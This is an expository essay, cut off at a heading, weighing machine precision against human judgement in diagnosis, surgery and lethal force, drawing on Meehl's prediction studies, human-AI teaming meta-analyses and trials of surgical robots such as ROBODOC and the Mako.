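# Machine precision and human judgement in surgery, life support and the use of lethal force

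## What the two sides mean by precision and judgement

Machines now perform or help with many tasks in which a mistake can kill. Surgical robots cut bone and tissue, defibrillators determine whether to shock a heart, air defence systems fire at incoming missiles within seconds, and military software generates lists of people to attack. Researchers have also built models that predict whether an unconscious patient would want life support. These uses have contributed to a long dispute over which decisions, if any, a person must make.

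Surgical robots and autonomous weapons are at opposite ends of the range. A surgical robot cuts into a patient to keep them alive or well, usually after the patient has consented and a surgeon has decided that the operation is worth doing. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input, and when the target is a person, it kills someone who has not consented. Both machines can use much the same engineering, including sensors, software that classifies the sensor data, and hardware that moves more steadily than a human hand. Someone who welcomes that steadiness in surgery may still object to the weapon, even if it would hit its intended target.

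### Terms

Precision is how closely repeated actions or measurements agree with one another. Accuracy is how close an action or answer comes to the correct one. People often confuse the two, but something can be precise without being accurate. Suppose a surgical plan calls for a cut 10 mm deep. In four practice cuts, a robot goes to 11.9, 12.0, 12.0 and 12.1 mm, and a surgeon goes to 9.0, 9.5, 10.5 and 11.0 mm. The robot is far more precise, because its cuts lie within 0.2 mm of one another while the surgeon's range over 2 mm. But the surgeon is more accurate, missing the planned depth by 0.75 mm on average while the robot misses by 2 mm. The robot will repeat its error in every patient until an engineer notices and shifts its setting by 2 mm, which would reduce its average miss to 0.05 mm. A similar adjustment would not help the surgeon, whose errors run in both directions.

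Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. A robot that completes 98 of 100 knee operations correctly on adults with ordinary anatomy has a reliability of about 0.98 for such adults, but that figure doesn't show how reliably it would operate on a child.

Judgement means deciding what to do in a particular case when no rule settles it. For example, a surgeon who finds a second growth during abdominal surgery that no scan had shown has to judge whether to remove it. Moral deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against an act, including whether its goal is right. A family and a doctor do this when they discuss whether a frail patient of ninety should have the operation at all. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. An artillery officer, for example, may judge range, weather and timing well in an attack that is morally wrong.

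A machine's autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without human input. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so it goes ahead if the person does nothing. In either arrangement, the person may not check carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make approval a formality.

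### The two arguments

The case for using the machine, which can go by the name of the error argument, runs as follows.

1. In a given task, the machine makes fewer serious errors than the people who would otherwise do it. (Empirical)
2. Fewer serious errors in that task mean fewer deaths. (Empirical)
3. When two ways of doing a task are open and one costs fewer lives, the people in charge have a duty to choose it, unless a stronger reason counts against it. (Moral)
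4. So the people in charge have a duty to use the machine, unless such a reason exists. (Conclusion)

Trials can test whether the machine makes fewer errors, and surgeons have run many on hip, knee and cancer operations. But fewer errors do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If a robot makes each operation safer, surgeons may be tempted to operate on people who would have done better without surgery, and an army with a more accurate weapon may attack more often.

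Anyone who calls a result an error also assumes that somebody has settled what the right result is. In surgery the standard is mostly the patient's health, while for a weapon it is usually somebody's decision about who may be killed. A weapon that hits exactly those people has made no error in this sense, even if the decision was wrong.

The case for keeping a person, or the judgement argument, has more steps.

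1. For some decisions about life and death, no rule fixed in advance covers every fact and reason that may bear on the case. (Empirical)
2. Whoever makes such a decision ought to weigh those reasons and ought to be able to answer for the result. (Moral)
3. A machine cannot do both. (Empirical as to weighing, moral as to answering)
4. A person in charge of the decision will do both. (Empirical)
5. So a person ought to make the decision. (Conclusion)

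The claim about what machines cannot do combines two claims, that they cannot weigh reasons and that they cannot bear responsibility. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a framework for dividing work between people and AI, describes AI as consistent and good at enforcing rules, but lists as weaknesses that it has no values of its own and "cannot bear responsibility". Weighing reasons is a matter of capability, so whether a program can do it may change with each generation of models. Bearing responsibility is different because it depends on what responsibility is. If it involves accepting blame, making amends or facing punishment, a more capable program is not obviously any closer to it.

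A responsibility gap occurs when no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the choice that caused it. Fear of such gaps is one reason people demand meaningful human control, which requires humans to understand, direct and answer for a machine's use of force or other grave acts. The moral objections to killing by machine build on the same premise.

The claim that the people in charge will actually deliberate tends to get too little attention. They may be tired, hurried or in the habit of pressing "approve". If so, the argument is still a reason for them to do better, but it is a much weaker reason to trust the present arrangement.

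The two arguments can both be partly right, so it helps to separate their empirical premises from their moral ones. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) consider a person advised by an AI that is more accurate than people are. They point out that this person can improve by always following the advice, but that it is then unclear why a person should be involved at all, unless for ethical or legal reasons. If the evidence strongly favours the machine, the judgement argument therefore has to rely on its moral premises.

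### Formulas against experts

Psychologists tested the empirical premises long before present-day AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on two ways of using facts about a person to forecast, for instance, whether a patient will recover or an offender will reoffend. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the two. In the clinical method a person thinks the case over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method a fixed procedure, such as an equation, turns the data into a decision. The methods differ in how the facts are combined, regardless of who gathered them. Meehl had only about 20 comparisons of the methods in 1954. By the 1990s there were 136 studies, and Grove and Meehl found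 the mechanical method equal or superior in almost all of them.

The advantage is modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled many studies, found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and most of the rest were close to draws. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the share of studies that favoured the clinician at no more than 5%. When the two methods are about equally accurate, the formula still tends to be the better choice in practice because it costs little to run.

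Precision, in the sense given above, is part of the explanation. A formula always gives the same answer for the same file, but a clinician may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Reviews of this literature also suggest that people are good at collecting information but noticeably worse at combining many pieces of it.

Meehl took the objections seriously, and in the book he quotes one from the psychologist Gordon Allport. Suppose 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport thought it a fallacy to conclude that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending, because each person is unique. The usual reply is that someone who has to act on many such cases will be right more often by following the frequencies, unless they can tell which individuals are the exceptions. The dispute then becomes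 whether people are any good at spotting exceptions, which researchers can test.

People are sometimes plainly right to overrule a formula. In Meehl's best-known example, an equation based on facts such as age and academic specialty gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation. Broken legs are so rare that none appeared in the data behind it, so it can't take the injury into account. A person can judge the injury's effect from general knowledge, without data on similar cases. "Broken leg" has since become the standard name for a decisive fact that a person knows and a formula lacks, and such facts are the best support in this literature for keeping a person involved.

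Clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula may act on imagined broken legs as well as real ones. If a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 cases out of 100 and a clinician reverses ten of its answers, more than five of those ten must have been wrong for the score to improve. Reversing ten at random would correct about two errors and introduce about eight, lowering the score from 80 to about 74. A more accurate formula leaves fewer errors to find, so the clinician has to be better at spotting them. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl found that clinicians given this freedom saw too many exceptions and made more mistaken corrections than sound ones.

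These studies concern predictions, which can eventually be checked against what happened. They do not test whether a parole board should release a prisoner with a 30% chance of reoffending. A formula can estimate that chance, but deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of a person's liberty requires moral deliberation.

### People working with AI

Research on modern AI repeats this comparison and adds a third case, the person and the machine working together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

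Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The result depended largely on which was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this is close to a test of keeping a human in the loop.

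Two tasks from one of the underlying studies show the pattern clearly. Both had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the older record of people overruling formulas. Explaining the AI's answer or showing a measure of its confidence made no significant difference on average.

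This is uncomfortable for the judgement argument, because a human veto probably makes decisions less accurate where the machine performs better, and so leads to more deaths where errors kill. Anyone who wants to keep the veto on moral grounds should be ready to say how much of this harm is acceptable. However, the experiments cover only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone, many participants were online workers or students, and the researchers' tasks may not resemble real use.

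Later work is a little more encouraging. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined whether participants in the same set of studies had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Berger and colleagues also caution that learning suffers when feedback is late, noisy or missing. Feedback on life-and-death decisions often has these problems. A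 doctor who withdraws life support does not find out whether the patient would have recovered, and an officer who approves a strike may never learn who died in it.

Studies limited to medicine have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits for teams, but they usually measured short-term task performance and seldom patient outcomes.

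### Diagnosis as a test of judgement

Recent results in diagnosis make it hard to defend the idea that machines supply the precision and people the judgement. Diagnosing a patient takes judgement in the sense defined above, because no rule determines which question to ask next, which test is worth its cost or when to stop looking.

The most prominent result comes from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an October announcement that accompanied a paper in *Science*. It compares Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, using simulated cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (IBTimes UK) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases,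 the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests the system ordered would also have cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians chose.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test works. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a single final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in answer to a specific request. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five, meaning that treatment would hardly change, counts as correct. MAI-DxO has a language model play five roles in turn. The first ranks the possible diseases, the second picks the tests that best tell them apart, and the third looks for evidence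 against the leading diagnosis. The fourth monitors costs, and the fifth checks for consistency.

One case shows what the five roles add. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the roles, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. The same model inside MAI-DxO raised the possibility early on, as a good physician might, that the patient had swallowed something on the ward. In response to its question, the patient admitted it, and a targeted test confirmed it, at a cost of $795.

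Most of the diagnostic ability seems to come from the general-purpose models beneath Microsoft's layer. *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* (UA.News) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. Microsoft's layer added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases. Inc. Russia reports that the layer raised the later GPT-5.5's score on hard cases from 72% to almost 87%, while the model scored about 85% on emergency cases with or without it.

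It is less clear how far these results apply to bedside care. Hard cases like these normally go to specialists or teams, and neither took part in the comparison. Nori and colleagues note that none of the journal cases involves a healthy patient, so the test cannot show how often the system would diagnose a disease that is not there. When a case file has no result for a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged only eight as possible problems, which suggests that leaks and obvious mistakes are rare, but the made-up results were still not measured in a patient. Human clinicians had also assembled the underlying records, including what a frightened or confused patient had let slip.

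The emergency cases were also a selective sample. Libnanews, in *Diagnóstico médico* (2026), reports that they came from patients who were later admitted to hospital, with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis on file, and that the selection excluded people who went straight to resuscitation. Physicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, some correct answers from both the doctors and the machine were marked wrong.

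Results from other studies are mixed. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that language models up to GPT-5 and Grok 4 were very good at naming a final diagnosis once the data were complete, but struggled at the open-ended start of a case. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's scores. One possible reason for the difference is that Microsoft's test grades the final answer and the bill, so a poor start has little effect on the score if the final answer is right. M3 Global Research describes a Harvard study that tested an older model, OpenAI's o1-preview, on training cases and the charts of 76 real emergency patients. The model's answers included the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, about 80% of the time.

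Even with these reservations, a gap of more than 30 percentage points on both sets of cases is too large to dismiss, and anyone who defends human judgement by claiming that machines can only measure and cut has to explain it. The study did not grade treatment, or the decision whether to treat a disease or leave a dying patient in peace. Microsoft plans a trial at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

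## Robot-assisted surgery in trials on hips, knees and cancer

Surgeons can test the first steps of the error argument directly by assigning patients at random to a robot or to ordinary instruments, measuring how closely each operation matched its plan, and following the patients for years. In joint replacement, robots have usually kept closer to the plan, but patients have gained little from this so far, and one early robot injured some patients. In cancer surgery, the results vary by organ.

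A surgeon planned or controlled the movements of every robot in these trials. ROBODOC, the oldest, cut bone along a path that software had computed from a surgeon's plan. With the Mako, a newer robot for joint surgery, the surgeon holds the robotic arm, which keeps the saw in the planned position. In cancer operations, the surgeon usually sits at a console, and instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements.

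### ROBODOC and the hip

In a hip replacement, the surgeon removes the ball at the top of the thigh bone and fits a metal stem, which carries an artificial ball, into the hollow of the bone. Surgeons working by hand shape that hollow with rasps, and the fit is never perfect. A stem without cement stays in place because bone grows onto it. According to *Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007), a history of the robot, doctors expected a closer fit to make the bone grow faster. They also expected exact positioning to improve the mechanics of the joint and so make the implant last longer.

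The machine began as a Japanese industrial assembly arm. A team led by the American engineer Russell Taylor started adapting it for surgery in 1988.

1. The surgeon put metal pins into the thigh bone, and the patient had a CT scan that showed both the bone and the pins.
2. At a planning computer, the surgeon chose a model of stem and set its place in a three-dimensional image of the bone. The software worked out the shape of the cavity.
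3. In the operating theatre, the surgeon opened the hip by hand, took the joint apart and cut off the head of the thigh bone.
4. The robot used the pins to match the scan to the patient's actual bone.
5. The robot milled the cavity in about 20 minutes, with a water-cooled cutter turning 70,000 times a minute. The surgeon followed the work on a monitor and could stop it.
6. The surgeon inserted the stem, put the joint back together and closed the wound. The socket in the pelvis remained manual work.

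During the milling, the surgeon was a human on the loop. Most of the judgement had gone into the plan, which the robot could not revise. If the surgeon noticed a reason to cut a different cavity, the only option was to stop the robot and continue by hand.

The US regulator did not approve ROBODOC because its makers had not supplied the extensive human studies that American law required. German law did not require clinical trials before a hospital could use such a device. An accident hospital in Frankfurt bought the first one in 1994, and regional broadcasters praised it. About 60 German hospitals came to own one, each paying more than a million marks. By 2004, surgeons had used it on roughly 10,000 patients in Germany, almost half of them in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt hospital told patients on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot.

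Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients, 74 to surgery with ROBODOC and 80 to surgery by hand. They used the same type of implant in both groups and followed the patients for two years.

| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in leg length, mean (standard deviation) | 0.18 cm (0.30) | 0.96 cm (0.93) |
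| Tilt of the stem within the bone, mean (standard deviation) | 0.34° (0.67) | 0.84° (1.23) |
| Average length of the operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Patients whose new hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Patients needing revision for repeated dislocation or severe limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot was more accurate and more precise. It left the legs within 2 mm of equal length on average, compared with almost a centimetre by hand, and its results varied about a third as much. Patients in the robot group did better on one clinical score at six months and on two at a year, but by two years the groups no longer differed on any of the trial's three scores.

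Eight of the 61 robotic patients (13%) needed a revision for dislocation or limping, compared with none of the 78 manual patients. A revision is a second operation to repair or replace the implant. The robotic group excludes 13 of the original 74 patients because the system failed and the surgeon finished by hand, which puts the robot's reliability at about 0.82. The manual group excludes two patients who had revisions for infection. These exclusions don't explain the gap. With everyone counted, the robotic rate would still be at least 8 of 74 (11%), and the manual rate would be 2 of 80 (2.5%).

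When surgeons reopened the eight hips, they found a ruptured gluteus medius tendon in every one. This muscle runs from the pelvis to the outer side of the upper thigh bone. It keeps the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg, so someone who loses it sinks to one side at every step. It also helps hold the ball of the hip in its socket. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations.

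This is plausible because the muscle is attached close to where the cutter has to enter. ROBODOC needed a wider opening than a surgeon's hand tools, milled in a straight line and did not yield when it met resistance. Ludwig Zichner, a Frankfurt orthopaedic surgeon who reoperated on several ROBODOC patients, told Caetano da Rosa that the milling had destroyed a good deal of soft tissue. In *Robotic surgery*, a 2005 commentary in Healio, the Kiel surgeon Joachim Hassenpflug also blames the retractors that held the wound open, and attributes nerve damage to the long, rigid clamping of the leg. The software planned the cavity from images of the bone and the pins. The plan did not include tendons, so a robot could tear one while following it to a fraction of a millimetre.

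One trial with eight such revisions can't show how common the injury was across 10,000 patients. But in 2004 the medical service of Germany's health insurers assessed 60 publications on ROBODOC and found no proof that the robot was better than surgery by hand. It also found a tendency towards more complications, including dislocations, nerve damage and infections. Hassenpflug thought clinics and suppliers had misused the robot as a marketing tool, but reported excellent results in difficult cases such as bones deformed by earlier fractures. For those patients, exact milling may have been worth the wider opening.

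German hospitals had stopped using the robot by early 2004, a year after the magazine *Der Spiegel* published patients' accounts of their injuries. About 200 legal cases were pending in 2007. A surgeon had planned and supervised every operation, so someone could be held responsible for the results, but patients found that hard to do. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim of a woman with nerve damage and a thrombosis. It accepted that the method was experimental and that her doctors therefore owed her a special warning, but held that they had warned her of the risk that came true. The regional court in Frankfurt considered a higher risk unproven because no scientific article had shown one, according to the patients' main lawyer, although Honl and colleagues' trial had by then been in print for four years.

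### RACER-Knee

Later robots for joint surgery leave the tool in the surgeon's hands. The best test of one is RACER-Knee, a British trial of the Mako that *The Lancet* published in August 2026. In a knee replacement, the surgeon saws off the worn ends of the thigh and shin bones and caps them with metal and plastic. The angles of the cuts determine how the hip, knee and ankle line up afterwards. According to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*, surgeons now use robots for 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia.

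The trial enrolled 339 patients with advanced arthritis at ten hospitals, 168 in the robotic group and 171 in the conventional one. All 33 surgeons had used the Mako before. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *A comparison of standard versus robotic total knee replacement* (2020), describes how the researchers isolated the effect of the robot. A computer assigned each patient to a group on the day of surgery, so surgeons could not steer patients they thought suitable towards the robot. Every patient had a CT scan beforehand, and the surgeon received a three-dimensional plan made from it, even for conventional surgery. Both groups received the same model of cemented implant.

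Neither the patients nor the people who assessed them knew which operation each patient had undergone. The robot needs pins in the shin bone, often placed through two small cuts, so surgeons made identical cuts in the conventional group without inserting pins. Vaishya (2026), an orthopaedic surgeon, adds in the commentary *RACER-Knee Trial* that the team used extra draping and concealed the operation notes. Such masking is rare in surgical trials. It was important here because the main outcome was the patients' own report, and somebody who knows that a robot has operated on them may expect a better knee and report one.

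The robot was more precise. Vaishya reports that the leg's alignment differed from the plan by an average of 2.0 degrees with the robot and 2.8 degrees without it. The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when patients are less aware of the artificial joint in daily life. A year after surgery, the robotic group averaged 49.2 and the conventional group 50.2. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the robotic group scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher.

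The interval covers the true differences that fit the data reasonably well, from a small benefit to a moderate harm. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 12 points, which they considered large enough to matter to patients, and the interval rules out a benefit of that size. Any average benefit at one year is therefore probably too small for most patients to notice.

Earlier research had looked more promising. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes*, a meta-analysis, pooled six studies with 542 participants and found that patients who had robotic surgery scored 5.6 points higher at one year. That is above the upper limit of RACER-Knee's interval, although the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. The six studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, so their average is not very reliable.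 Vaishya describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational or small and often unmasked, and any of these weaknesses could have exaggerated the benefit of robotic surgery.

The robot had no other meaningful advantage in the trial. The two groups had similar pain in hospital and at a year, opioid use, time to discharge and ability to walk. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event, so the Mako showed no sign of the harm that ROBODOC had done. Robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more, which made them poor value by the National Health Service's usual standards over the first year. Stryker, which makes the Mako, paid the extra costs of the robotic operations but took no part in the analysis.

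The team will follow the patients for ten years. A badly placed implant may wear or loosen long after the pain of the operation has gone, so precision could still benefit patients later. The best early evidence comes from two studies of British registry data published in *The BMJ* in September 2026. HealthDay's *Implant, Patient Survival Do Not Differ* (2026) reports that 98.8% of hip implants were still in place after five years in both the robotic and the conventional group. For total knee replacements, the figures were 98.6% with the robot and 98.5% without.

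The one benefit in the hip study was that revisions for a badly positioned implant occurred at about half the rate in the robotic group (hazard ratio 0.53). Better precision should have this effect, but surgeons also revise hips for other reasons, including infection and fracture, and the reduction was too small to lower the overall revision rate. There was no similar benefit in knees.

The registry studies are much larger than RACER-Knee, with more than 32,000 robotic operations between them, but they were not randomised. Hindustan Times' *Robotic hip, knee surgeries no better than conventional ones* reports that the researchers matched patients on age, weight, diagnosis, implant type and other factors, and that follow-up averaged only two and a half years. Unmeasured differences could hide a benefit or a harm. The researchers nevertheless questioned the National Health Service's plan to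 expand robotic surgery sevenfold by 2035, since a robot costs about £1 million and adds £1,000 to £2,500 to each operation.

### Target error and execution error

In the university's account, Edward Davis, one of RACER-Knee's two chief investigators, says surgeons need to better understand the ideal position for a knee implant, and how it varies between patients, before they can take advantage of the robots' precision. He does not regard the result as a condemnation of the robots. Hassenpflug made a similar point in 2005 about ROBODOC, which could work to within a tenth of a millimetre in some cases, but surgeons did not know the right implant position that precisely. They were unsure, for example, whether to correct an abnormal twist in the thigh bone or leave it alone.

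Execution error is the gap between the surgical plan and what the surgeon or robot does. Target error is the gap between the plan and the best position for that patient. A robot that follows the plan accurately reduces only execution error. In RACER-Knee, the operating surgeon chose the alignment in both groups, so there was no reason to expect the robot to reduce target error.

The two combine in a way that makes the smaller one count for less than one might expect. Suppose that for one patient the plan is off by *t* degrees and the cut then departs from the plan by *e* degrees, with a plus or minus sign to show the direction. The result is off by *t* + *e*, and the square of that is *t*² + 2*te* + *e*². If execution errors go either way equally often, whatever the target error, the middle term averages out to zero over many patients. What remains is

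total error = √(target error² + execution error²),

where each error is a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

In an invented example, the target error is 3 degrees, and the execution error is 2.8 degrees by hand and 2.0 with a robot. The execution errors resemble those in RACER-Knee, although the trial reported simple averages. The target error is an assumption, because nobody can measure it without knowing the best position.

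| Invented case | Target error | Execution error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.0° | 2.8° | 4.1° |
| With the robot | 3.0° | 2.0° | 3.6° |
| With a perfect robot | 3.0° | 0° | 3.0° |
| By hand, with a better plan | 1.5° | 2.8° | 3.2° |
| With the robot and a better plan | 1.5° | 2.0° | 2.5° |

The robot cuts the execution error by 29% but the total error by only 12%. A surgeon with ordinary instruments and a better plan does better than the robot with the old plan. The example also supports Davis's hope, because the robot's precision helps more when the plan is better. It takes 0.7 degrees off the total error with a good plan and 0.5 with a poor one.

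Another possible explanation for RACER-Knee's result is that a knee tolerates errors of a few degrees, so most patients do equally well anywhere within that range. In that case, neither a better plan nor a steadier saw would improve the average result. Robots might still help by preventing occasional large errors, and Vaishya suggests looking at the patients with the worst scores for this reason. The lower rate of hip revisions for bad positioning would fit that idea.

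Trials that compare different targets can help distinguish between the explanations. Mechanical alignment, a common target, puts the centres of the hip, knee and ankle in a straight line. Functional alignment adjusts the position to the patient's own ligaments and anatomy. If target error limits the robots' results, the better target should produce better knees. *Functional Versus Mechanical Alignment in Robotic-Assisted Primary Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a review of randomised trials comparing the two, shows that this evidence is still weak. The reviewers rated one trial at high risk of bias, partly because its analysis excluded some patients after random assignment, and had some concerns about the trials by Manara and by MacDessi and their colleagues.

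### Cervical cancer

The main question in cancer surgery is whether the disease comes back and whether the patient survives. Surgeons can remove a tumour through one large cut (open surgery) or through several small ones, using a camera and long instruments (minimally invasive or keyhole surgery). In keyhole surgery, the surgeon either holds the instruments, as in ordinary laparoscopy, or controls them from a console, as in robot-assisted surgery. Patients tend to lose less blood and leave hospital sooner after keyhole surgery, and surgeons had widely adopted it for early cervical cancer before any large randomised trial measured survival.

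The LACC trial, published in 2018, was the first to do so. It studied radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb, the cervix, the tissue around them and the upper part of the vagina. The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial of Minimally Invasive vs Open Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy* reports that 33 centres around the world randomly assigned 631 women between 2008 and 2017, 319 to keyhole and 312 to open surgery. The researchers expected to show that keyhole surgery was no worse, but the trial stopped early because women in the keyhole group were doing worse.

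Ramirez and Coleman published the final analysis, *LACC Trial*, in 2024, with survival at four and a half years. Houston Methodist's *Outcomes Research* reports that 85% of the women were alive and free of disease after keyhole surgery, against 96% after open surgery. The keyhole operation had looked gentler in the first weeks, but overall survival was 90.6%, against 96.2% after open surgery, or about one additional death for every 18 women who had the keyhole operation.

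Where the cancer returned gives a clue to the cause. Carcinomatosis, in which tumours are scattered over the lining of the abdomen, made up 23% of recurrences after keyhole surgery and 9% after open surgery. Cancer cells spilled during the operation could explain this pattern. In keyhole surgery, surgeons often place a device inside the womb to move it, and the device can press on or break up the tumour. They also inflate the abdomen with gas and may cut through the top of the vagina from inside the abdomen, which can expose the tumour to the abdominal cavity. Researchers have proposed each of these steps as a cause, and differences in surgeons' experience may also have contributed. The trial did not vary these factors separately, so it cannot show which one was responsible.

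If spillage is the cause, greater precision would not prevent it, because even a very exact cut lets cells escape if it is made where any cut would. A change in method might prevent it. TrialX describes a trial in which surgeons using a robot enclose the tumour before they open the vagina. The trial compares recurrence-free survival after this procedure and after open surgery.

Only 15.6% of the keyhole group in LACC, about 50 women, had robot-assisted surgery, which is far too few to judge it separately. The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless warned, as quoted in The Cancer Letter, that robotic surgery for women's cancers "may be associated with diminished long-term survival". The agency called the evidence limited and preliminary, but told manufacturers that it might now require trials to measure cancer outcomes for much longer than 30 days.

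A later trial, RACC, is meant to answer the question for robot-assisted surgery. It has assigned 900 women with early cervical cancer at hospitals across Europe to robot-assisted or open radical hysterectomy, and its main outcome is survival without recurrence. The results are not out yet, and BiotechHunter's *Robot-assisted Approach to Cervical Cancer* lists March 2027 as the expected completion date for the main measurements.

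The first results, on complications and recovery, appeared in October 2026. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026), 5.7% of patients in the robotic group had a complication during the operation, against 10.0% in the open-surgery group. touchONCOLOGY's *ESGO26* (2026), which reported the same two rates from a congress in February, gives the 95% confidence interval for the reduction as 0.6 to 8.0 percentage points. Most of the difference was in less serious complications. Within 30 days after the operation, 33.4% of the robotic group and 34.8% of the open group had a complication. Rates of serious complications, readmissions and repeat operations were similar.

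The robot made the operation itself somewhat safer, but the benefit had largely disappeared a month later. The harm in LACC took years to emerge, which is a reason not to be reassured by even this modest result. Karolinska Institutet, whose researchers lead the trial, warns against using these first results to judge whether the robot is safe for treating cancer.

### Bladder and colorectal cancer

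Keyhole surgery has not shown the same danger in bladder cancer. A British trial of 338 patients compared robot-assisted with open removal of the bladder. ICT&health's *Robotchirurgie verlaagt kans op heroperatie niet altijd* reports that 21% of the robotic group returned to hospital within 90 days, against 32% of the open group, and that robotic patients went home two days earlier on average. The ASCO Post's *Postoperative outcomes with robot assisted vs open radical cystectomy for bladder cancer* adds that the cancer came back in 18% of the robotic group and 16% of the open group, and that 14.3% of the robotic group and 14.7% of the open group died. Median follow-up was only 18 months, so differences could still appear later. The investigators were unsure how much the extra days at home mattered clinically.

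The faster recovery is hard to credit to precision, because the robotic patients also had smaller wounds than those who had open surgery. Ordinary keyhole surgery might have brought some of the same benefit. To find out what the robot adds, researchers have to compare it with surgeons who work through the same small cuts by hand.

ICT&health also describes a study of 578 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum that compared robotic surgery with ordinary laparoscopy. Patients reported less pain and used fewer opioids after robotic surgery. Neither finding shows whether the robot removes the cancer more completely or makes it less likely to return.

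There is reason to expect some benefit from using a robot in rectal surgery. The lower rectum lies deep in the narrow pelvis, where long straight instruments are hard to angle. The robot's instruments bend at the tip like a wrist, and the robot holds the camera still.

Rectal surgeons also have a clearer target than knee surgeons. They broadly agree that the rectum and the envelope of fatty tissue around it should come out in one piece, and a pathologist can check the specimen afterwards. Because there is less doubt about where to cut, cutting more accurately can help more.

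## Robots that operate without a surgeon's hand on the controls

In the trials on hips, knees and cancer, a surgeon chose every place to cut, either in a plan or by moving the instruments during the operation. Researchers have since built robots whose software identifies a duct or an artery in camera images and works out where to clip or cut. These robots can make target errors as well as execution errors, since they may cut precisely through the wrong duct or artery. Nearly all the evidence on them comes from animals, and most of that from the organs of dead pigs.

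### Levels of autonomy

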